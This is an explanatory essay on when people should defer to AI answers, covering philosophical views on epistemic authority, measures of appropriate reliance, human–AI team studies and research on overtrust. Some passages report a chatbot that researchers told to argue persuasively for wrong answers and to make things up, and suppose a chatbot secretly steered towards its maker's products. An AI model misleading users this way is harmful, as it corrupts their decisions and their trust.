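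The argument is a strong one against overruling the AI whenever you feel inclined to, but its last step goes too far. You might have a special reason to think a particular question is one of the seven where you are right and the AI is wrong. Even if you never overrule it, you need not discard your reasons. You could weigh them, find them too weak to change the answer, and still be right on 90 questions.

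Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann offer an argument that also covers how confident you should be. Grundmann illustrates it in *Preemptive Authority* with Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that they are, but Einstein has almost certainly considered that experience and weighed it better than she can. If she weighs it again, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than he is, and she has good reason to think that his level of confidence fits the evidence better than hers would. So it would be irrational for her to count her experience separately.

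Grundmann compares hearing an expert's verdict to learning that a red light is shining on some objects that look red. Once you know about the light, the fact that the objects look red is no longer evidence that they are red, however vivid the colour. Similarly, once a layperson knows the expert's verdict, their own evidence no longer counts, however convincing it feels.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a layperson could keep her own evidence and give the authority's view enough weight to always outweigh it. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that this may work for plain belief but not for degrees of confidence, since evidence with any weight will shift that confidence slightly. Lackey also suggests that the layperson follow the authority except when she is sure it is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure of falsehoods, sometimes because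 they know so little about the subject.

The Monty Hall puzzle supports Hexsel's reply. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Grundmann cites research in which about 85% of people refused to switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. A person who overruled a reliable adviser whenever its advice seemed obviously wrong would reject the advice to switch, and would lose the car twice as often as someone who followed it.

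### What you may know that the authority does not

Authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. His careful calculations gave an altitude of 9,500 feet, but his instructor told him that 5,500 was enough, changed the route and left without explaining why. Bocheński did as he was told. The instructor knew the route by heart, so obeying him may well have been sensible, but Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the original plan.

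Grundmann allows for such cases by limiting preemption. Preemption does not apply if you have reason to believe that you hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside their field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. It also replaces only your reasons within the expert's field, so you can still reject a physicist's theory because it contradicts itself or because most other physicists reject it.

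Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening. A layperson looks up at a clear sky that evening and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann say the layperson may rely on this observation because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, which puts the question outside the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would then also lose authority over the question if the layperson did see the comet. The exception for evidence the expert lacks is a simpler way to handle the case, because the astronomer made the prediction before anyone could look and so could not have taken into account what the layperson saw.

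Another objection applies when you and the authority agree. Suppose you believe something for a good reason and then learn that an authority believes it too. Preemption requires you to stop basing your belief on your own reason. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy argue that this can leave you worse off, because two good reasons usually support a belief better than one. Preemptionists answer that if the authority has already used your reason, relying on it as well would count it twice. Jäger replies that the authority's endorsement of a reason is a different fact from the reason itself. That is true, but your reason could still add no support if the authority's verdict already takes full account of it.

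Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who grow up in a corrupt community. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth. If those leaders' verdicts replace the person's own reasons, the person has little left to question them with. Jäger notes that such leaders are not authorities on his definition, because they are not better placed to know. But he admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong authorities. Grundmann says that followers can often learn that experts elsewhere disagree. He concedes, though, that in an isolated community it may be rational to accept a trusted pastor's false claim that women are morally inferior to men.

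Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI because AI systems can shape what users see and, unlike people, don't hesitate or express doubt. That description fits a system that returns only a label or a score better than current chatbots, which can express doubt and offer reasons. Chatbot users are also rarely as isolated as the pastor's followers, since most can consult other sources. The danger is greatest for people who use the same system to get their news and to check it.

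Lackey also objects that experts can abuse their authority. In one of her cases, a doctor assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only to what an authority really believes. The doctor is lying, and his behavior gives the patient good reason to doubt his word. This reply is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may have no beliefs to compare with its statements. If a company instructs its chatbot to recommend the company's own products, users may get no sign that a recommendation differs from the system's best estimate. They therefore need some reason to think the answers are meant to be accurate before preemption can be considered.

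### How much the choice matters

The 90/70 example shows when the two views lead to different decisions. On its own, the AI's answer has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and yours 7 to 3. If you agree, multiplying the odds gives 21 to 1, or about 95%. If you disagree, dividing 9 by 7/3 gives about 3.9 to 1 in favour of the AI's answer, or 79%. With preemption you would be 90% confident in both cases.

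| | Your confidence in the AI's answer with preemption | With total evidence |
|---|---|---|
| You agree, and your evidence is worth 70% | 90% | 95% |
| You disagree, and your evidence is worth 70% | 90% | 79% |
| You disagree, and your evidence is worth 95% | 90% | 32% |

In the first two rows, both views favour the AI's answer, so people who follow either view will be right on 90 questions out of 100. But only those who weigh the evidence will notice that the 34 disagreements are riskier than the 66 agreements, which can affect what they do. If the stakes again call for odds better than 4 to 1, the overall odds of 9 to 1 are good enough, but the odds of 3.9 to 1 on the disagreements are slightly too low.

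In the last row, the views lead to different answers. Suppose you were in the Boston park, and evidence of that kind is right 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds that Grok is right to call the clip old are then 9 to 19, a probability of 32%, so you should reject its verdict. Grundmann would probably agree, because Grok did not have your memory of the park.

The calculation assumes that your errors and the AI's are independent. Suppose the AI already has all your evidence and has weighed it properly. Your opinion would then add no information to the AI's answer, and your confidence should stay at 90% whether or not you agree with it. In this case, weighing the total evidence leads to the same result as preemption. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the AI has properly considered what you know.

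You also have to recognise when your evidence is unusually good. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and you feel sure enough to overrule it on one question in ten. If the AI is also right on 90% of those questions, overruling it helps only if you are right on more than 90% of them. Being right on 95% would raise your overall accuracy from 90% to 90.5%, while being right on only 70% would lower it to 88%. Having been in the park is a much better reason to overrule the AI than a strong impression that it must be wrong.

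### Lange's four conditions

Lange rejects preemption for AI and proposes a total evidence view. Lange's rule is that if an AI is a recognised authority on a question, you should defer to it unless one of four conditions holds. Each condition resembles an exception that Grundmann allows for human experts.

| Withhold or revisit deference if | Similar exception in Grundmann's account |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | The judgment lies outside the expert's field |
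| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The expert makes logical mistakes |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | Most other experts disagree |
| You have independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider | You have reason to believe that the expert lacks some of your evidence |

The two camps therefore differ less in practice than their names suggest. *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann, 2026) also aims to take experts' authority seriously while keeping them open to laypeople's scrutiny. The main differences are that Lange would have you reconsider when a single comparable authority disagrees, and would let your own reasons affect your confidence.

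Lange claims that the rule has practical benefits. Doctors who keep looking for reasons not to defer may preserve skills they would lose by accepting every output. The rule also supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, because somebody has to notice when one of the conditions holds. And it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that has not been shown to be reliable. These benefits depend on whether users can apply the conditions, some of which are much harder for an ordinary chatbot user to apply than others.

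Users can most easily tell that a question is outside the area where an AI is reliable when the AI has a narrow purpose. If doctors have tested an imaging system only on adult chest X-rays, a radiologist knows not to rely on it for a child's wrist. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost anything, and Grok's reply about the Boston clip gave readers no sign that chatbots often misjudge new footage. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a related tension for laypeople between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something because that authority says so. Users need their own judgment to work out where a chatbot is reliable, even if they then defer to it on the question itself.

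Recurring errors are hard for one person to spot. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, a user who checks twenty randomly chosen answers has about a one-in-eight chance of finding no errors. Most people check fewer than that, and they may check only the answers that look suspicious. Spotting a pattern usually requires records from many users or from someone who tests the system.

Users can easily look for a conflicting authority by asking a second chatbot. But they may not know whether it is comparably reliable, or whether both chatbots relied on the same web page. If users refused to defer whenever any other chatbot disagreed, they could keep asking until one did. In the Boston case, a reader who found the BBC Verify report had a much better reason to reconsider, because BBC Verify's staff had searched for earlier copies of the footage.

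The condition about missing evidence is the one lay users are best placed to apply, because they often know things they have not typed into the chat, such as what a relative said or what a street looked like that morning. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking it to reassess. That can help, but training can reward pleasing answers, so a chatbot may also change its answer when given a bad reason. The user learns more if the chatbot can explain why the new fact matters in a way the user can check.

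The rule also applies only to an AI that counts as an authority. Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify, and names carefully validated medical imaging systems among those that come close. Preemption therefore doesn't apply to most chatbot answers. The chatbot's reliability is uncertain, so the user should give its answer as much weight as the evidence for its accuracy supports.

### Moral questions and understanding why

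On some questions, people want to understand why an answer is right as well as know what it is, and an authority's verdict may not give them that understanding. In an example from Grundmann's article, a student thinks an argument is invalid, but his logic instructor tells him it is valid and has no time to explain. He should believe her, and he may then know that the argument is valid. But he still doesn't understand why, so he could easily make the same mistake with the next argument.

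Jäger describes a kind of authority that suits this aim better. Like Socrates in Plato's dialogues, such an authority may not know the answer but can help people see which reasons are good and how they fit together. Good teachers usually want pupils to find where their own reasoning went wrong, not to replace it with the teacher's conclusion. People can use a chatbot in a similar way by asking it for the strongest considerations on each side and trying to reach a conclusion before asking for its verdict.

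Understanding matters especially in ethics. Many people who would take a stranger's word about train times find it odd to take anyone's word that eating meat is wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills discusses a woman who accepts this claim from a reliable friend without thinking it through. Hills grants that the woman might know that eating meat is wrong. But the woman could not explain why or work out what follows for similar cases, such as wearing leather. Hills considers this a serious loss because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right and can justify it to others.

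Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference seems odd if there are moral facts that some people know better than others. One possible explanation is that a supposed moral expert's record is hard to check. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the next day's weather, but scoring an adviser's moral verdicts requires making your own moral judgments. This is a problem for the track-record argument, since nobody can establish in the same way that an AI is right on 90% of moral questions.

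Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask friends for moral advice and that doing so can be responsible, for example when they suspect that their own interests are biasing them. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer can expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged. He imagines someone who tends to support his country's wars at first and later regrets it, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. When the next war comes, it would be self-indulgent for him to insist on his own judgment to preserve his moral understanding, since other people would be harmed if he were wrong.

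Enoch's argument is convincing where there is good evidence that the adviser judges better. His example also suggests a partial answer to McGrath, because the man in it has, on reflection, come to agree with his friend's past verdicts. A user could keep a similar record of a chatbot's advice, but would have to make sure any later agreement did not come from talking further with the same chatbot. Many moral decisions also depend on ordinary facts, such as whether a medicine is safe for a child, and a chatbot's accuracy on these can be tested.

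Experiments suggest people are open to moral advice from AI but may not judge it well. In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had produced arguments for both sides on different occasions, and participants' judgments shifted towards whichever side they had read, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much it had influenced them. Since the two pieces of advice contradicted each other, at least one pushed people in the wrong direction.

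Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Given the earlier experiment, these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right.

People's willingness to defer also depends on their general attitudes. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people between late 2022 and early 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan. Those who trusted automation more were more inclined to defer to AI, particularly in high-stakes scenarios such as criminal justice. In ethically sensitive scenarios, deference was also related to moral attitudes, measured with questions about matters such as respect for authority. The survey recorded what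 people said about imagined situations, so it doesn't show how they would act or whether deferring would improve their decisions.

### When many people defer to one source

Deferring to an AI can make each member of a group more accurate but make the group's majority answer less accurate. Suppose 25 people are each right on 70% of yes/no questions and make their errors independently. Their majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%. Whenever the AI is wrong, all 25 people are wrong, so none of them can point out the mistake.

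Even weak opinions can be valuable if they are independent. Grundmann gives the example of 1,000 laypeople who do a sum independently, each with a slightly better than even chance of getting it right. If they all reach the same answer, it outweighs the answer of an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, 55 people who all agree are enough. But if all 1,000 copied their answer from one chatbot, their agreement would be no better evidence than the chatbot's answer alone.

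Real groups fall between these extremes, because people who read the same newspapers already tend to make the same mistakes. Wide use of a few chatbots could make this worse, especially if they learned from similar text or search the same websites. Marchal and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI models already affect people's political beliefs, choice of words and cognitive abilities. This research doesn't show that people's errors have become more alike, but it makes that a reasonable concern.

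Grundmann considers a version of this worry about two moral philosophers, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot. If one were slightly more reliable and the other simply deferred, a fruitful debate would end. Grundmann replies that what a person should believe can differ from what helps inquiry, and that experts who disagree often have different evidence. The first point suggests a way to defer to an AI while keeping an independent check on it. The 25 people could each write down an answer before consulting the AI, then rely on the AI's answer in their own decisions.

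This works only while people can still form useful opinions of their own. If years of deference lowered each person's accuracy from 70% to 55%, a majority of the 25 would be right only about 69% of the time, even if everyone answered independently. A group that wants to catch an AI's mistakes therefore has a reason to keep practising on some questions without it, although each member would do better on those questions by deferring.

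## What appropriate reliance is and how it is measured

Human-factors researchers judge how people use an AI's advice against a standard called *appropriate reliance*. In its simplest version, people rely appropriately on an AI if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this every time without already knowing the answers, so researchers disagree about what to expect of people instead.

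### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch a machine on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for how this will affect the people who work with the machine.

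All of these occur with AI. A student uses a chatbot when she asks it to test her vocabulary and then closes it to write her essay. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite a case of misuse, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US court sanctioned attorneys for submitting legal authorities that an AI had made up. It is disuse when a radiologist ignores a well-tested imaging system because an older one was bad. A publisher would be abusing AI if it replaced its fact-checkers with a chatbot and left one editor to approve 500 verdicts a day, more than anyone could examine.

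Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers overlook how rare the event being detected is. Suppose a newsroom's software flags 90% of manipulated images and 10% of genuine ones, and one image in 100 is manipulated. Out of 1,000 images, it flags 9 of the 10 manipulated ones and 99 of the 990 genuine ones. Only one flag in twelve is right, so the editors may start to ignore the flags and miss the nine manipulated images among them.

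### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether people misuse or neglect a machine depends partly on how much they trust it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe several ways trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do.

*Calibration* is how closely trust in a machine matches its capability. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

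*Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answer questions about the day's news far less accurately without web search. A user whose trust in the answers falls only from 90% with search to 85% without it has poor resolution.

*Specificity* is how much a user's trust depends on the particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a user might trust a chatbot to summarise a document but not to work out when a video was filmed. With high temporal specificity, the user would trust it less in the first hours after an event than a week later, when more reliable reports are available.

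A general willingness to trust machines is different from misuse. Lee and See describe an experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Using a trust questionnaire to predict who would miss more failures would therefore have picked out the wrong group.

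### Two measures of reliance

Some researchers try to measure reliance directly by counting how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that neither count shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Agreement may also have nothing to do with the AI, since a person may have reached the same answer independently.

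In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants deal with this by answering each question before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues then calculate two shares, leaving out questions on which the person and the AI agreed at first:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the questions on which the person was wrong and the AI right. It is the share of these on which the person switches to the AI's answer.
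- *Relative self-reliance* covers the questions on which the person was right and the AI wrong. It is the share of these on which the person holds firm.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and a person on 60, and their errors are independent. The person switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 32 questions that only the AI got right, and keeps their own answer on 6 of the 12 that only the person got right.

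| Who was right at first | Questions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 48 |
| Only the AI | 32 | 24 |
| Only the person | 12 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. The AI raised the person's score from 60 to 78, but the person would have scored 80 by always following its advice.

To score above 80, the person must catch more of the AI's errors than they override of its right answers. Here they caught 6 errors and overrode 8 right answers. The score would rise to 81 if they kept their own right answer on 9 of the 12 questions instead of 6, or if they switched to the AI's right answer on 27 of the 32 instead of 24. Someone who overruled the AI only twice, and was right both times, would score 82 with a relative self-reliance of 17%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two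 first answers would score 92, because both were wrong on the other 8 questions.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for a team to be more accurate than either member. The person and the AI must make different errors, and at least one must be able to correct the other's. If the person in the example had been right on only 2 of the AI's 20 errors, the team would have scored at most 82, even with perfect choices.

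Other researchers have proved that knowing whether the person or the AI is more accurate overall is generally not enough to do better than both. The person also needs clues about the particular case. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Lange and Grundmann recognise the same kind of advantage when they let people depart from an authority that lacks some of the evidence they have.

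Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations switched to it on 29.6% of the reviews that only the AI had judged correctly, and kept their own answer on 71.9% of the reviews that only they had judged correctly. The researchers describe the 29.6% as severe under-reliance. But they had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on only half, and participants were right on about 55% without help. Someone who knew both accuracy rates would have had little reason to switch, unless something about a particular review suggested that the AI was right.

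### Good decisions and right answers

People can decide well and still end up with a wrong answer. If a user knows only that a chatbot is right on 90% of questions of a certain kind, accepting its answer is sensible, but the simplest definition of appropriate reliance would count that as a mistake one time in ten. By contrast, a reader who rejected Grok's claim about the Boston clip purely out of dislike for Grok's owner would have been right by luck.

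*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the score of an ideal decision-maker with a baseline. The ideal decision-maker sees the question, the human's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the one more likely to be right. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The gap between the ideal score and the baseline is the most that choosing case by case could add.

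They also split a person's losses into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. In the example above, the baseline is 80. Suppose the clues are good enough for an ideal decision-maker to score 92 by following the AI on 32 of the 44 disagreements. The real person followed it on 30. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 30 times would score 90, so the person lost 2 points by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it on the wrong questions. Helping this person see when the AI is wrong would do much more good than telling them to trust it slightly more.

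Counting errors alone can suggest the wrong remedy. The person accepted 14 wrong answers from the AI, including 8 they had already reached on their own, and rejected 8 right ones. They would have scored higher by following the AI every time, even though these counts suggest that over-reliance was the main problem. Guo and colleagues report the same kind of contradiction in published research.

A reanalysis of an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this only slightly worsened their results. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker could have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so participants had almost no chance of beating it.

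The ideal score is hard to estimate because each question may be unique. Guo and colleagues base their main calculations on an upper limit that assumes every outcome could be known from the clues, which can make people's choices look worse than they were. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, but it remains uncertain how much of the loss people could have avoided.

Their framework also exposes a weakness in Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which counts reliance as appropriate only if the team beats both the person and the AI. If the AI is more accurate than the person and nothing indicates when it is wrong, the best policy is always to follow it. Schemmer and colleagues agree with that policy, but their definition would not count it as appropriate reliance because the team would only match the AI's score.

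### How human-AI teams have performed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early comparison of people, AI and the two together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

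When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason, based on the track-record argument, may be that a much stronger AI is right in most disagreements.

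*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers published in October 2026, covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but among the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

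AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many probably tested models weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models should make people who use AI more accurate, but they could make it harder for people to improve on the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in some of the seven medical cases they studied, in which the AI's large advantage seemed to discourage people from correcting it.

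Some of the disappointing results may come from how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had a single session with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which they learned the right answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations did better than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12 with this feedback and worse by 0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference.

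Experienced people working with a stronger AI can outperform it in the right conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 expert trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4%. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which AI teammate to believe would have scored 77.6%. Over successive rounds, the teams became much better at choosing the right answer when their AI teammates disagreed. However, the questions suited teamwork because the writers had designed them so that people and AI would have different strengths.

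The trivia players also had to decide, for some questions, whether to let an AI answer without first seeing what it would say. They could mute an AI for the rest of a game, and doing so raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Decisions like these depend more on an AI's record because there is no answer to examine yet.

Answers from people and AI can also be combined without asking one person to choose between them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups of people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out.

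### When an answer is worth checking

People who are unsure whether to follow an AI can often check its answer first. A check is worth making if

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check catches the error) × (loss from the error) > cost of the check

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an answer is wrong, and a check that costs $5 of the user's time would catch 80% of such errors. If acting on a wrong answer would lose the user $1,000, the check is worth 5% × 80% × $1,000, or $40, so it is well worth making. If the error would lose only $50, the check is worth $2, and the user should skip it. The check breaks even at a loss of $125.

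The chance of error should be the chatbot's error rate on this kind of question, which is why the specificity of trust matters. If the chatbot is wrong on 40% of questions about new footage, the same check is worth $16 even when only $50 is at stake. A check's value depends just as much on the share of errors it catches. If asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" catches only one error in ten, it is worth $5 in the $1,000 case, while a search that catches eight in ten is worth $40.

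The rule assumes that checking never leads the user to reject a right answer. If 95% of answers are right, checking leads the user to reject 1% of those, and each such mistake costs $200, then the value of a check falls by 95% × 1% × $200, or $1.90.

Checking an AI verdict is more worthwhile when the verdict is public, because one error can affect many people. If believing a false verdict would cost each reader ten cents, no single reader has reason to spend $5 checking it. But if 10,000 readers would believe it, the total loss is $1,000, so the person about to post it should check it first. A reader who checks it and posts the result can also save the others from having to check.

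Some evidence suggests that people respond to these trade-offs. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when a right answer mattered more, for example to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. It is harder to tell whether people check often enough. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify users' replies in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Of the 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The records don't show what users looked up elsewhere or how much was at stake, so the figure could reflect too little checking or about the right amount.

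Judging each answer separately also undervalues checking, because users who check an answer learn about the chatbot as well as that answer. Users who never check low-stakes answers won't find out how often those answers are wrong, and may keep relying on an outdated estimate of the error rate. Checking a few at random, including ones that look fine, would give them a better estimate to use when more is at stake.

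## How overtrust forms

People who work with a machine that rarely fails tend to check it less over time. Human-factors researchers call this *complacency*. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Some complacency is sensible, since nobody has time to watch a reliable machine constantly, but watching less makes people more likely to miss the rare failure.

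In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied *automation bias*, which is using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's advice despite contradictory evidence. Suppose an editor asks a chatbot to check an article. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a wrong date because the chatbot didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she changes a correct date because the chatbot flagged it as wrong, even though her notes confirm the original date. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

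Other researchers found people trusting machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it, even when it forecast better than a person. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Both can be true if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes. People may then keep trusting a chatbot too much, because its mistakes are often hard to see.

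*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people come to trust chatbots faster than industrial machines, and that their trust is less well matched to what the chatbots can do. Factory operators learn how far to trust a machine through training, standard procedures and certification. Chatbot users usually get none of these, and may assume that a chatbot is knowledgeable because it writes fluently. The paper does not measure any of this, but several recent experiments test parts of it.

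### Trust starts high and falls with feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

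The table shows the share of participants whose final answer in the fifth conversation was the AI's. Those who received feedback had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation.

| Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
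| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the AI that had been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In the last two rows, the AI always argued for a wrong answer, so every participant who switched gave up a right answer they had been confident about.

Participants relied heavily on the AI before it had any track record. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, while 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser switched to the adviser's. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A good track record can raise reliance further, as the 67% in the table suggests, but reliance is usually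 already too high to rise much.

The comparison with human advisers is less striking than it looks, because the advisers were other participants who had to argue for randomly assigned answers, which contradicted their own about half the time. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. People relied more on a fluent AI than on a stranger with no special knowledge, but they might not prefer it to a physics teacher. The researchers called both the AI and the humans "an advisor", but 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

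Some participants noticed that the AI was unreliable but followed it anyway. In the experiment where people got no feedback on questions they were unsure about, they rated the consistently wrong AI as making more mistakes than the consistently right one, but followed both equally often. With feedback, participants rated the wrong AI's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% still ended up with its answer.

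Participants who were unsure couldn't tell from the conversation whether the AI was right. On the final questions of the first experiment, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Being persuaded was therefore almost no evidence that the AI's answer was correct. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A chatbot that is wrong by accident may argue less skilfully. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and five short conversations may teach people less than months of use.

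### An available answer replaces "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made participants choose an answer, but in everyday life people can also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how having an AI available affects that choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

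In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the model, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results, and people declined 35% of the time without it and 1% with it.

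Across the three experiments that scored correctness, participants with no money at stake were right on 27.5% of questions without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they remembered or could have guessed correctly, rather than only replacing "I don't know" with a wrong guess. They had seen the film, so they had evidence that the AI probably lacked. This is one of the situations in which Lange and Grundmann would allow people to depart from an authority's verdict.

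Participants also became much more confident with the AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI or any money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence about matched their accuracy overall. With the AI, their average rating was 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

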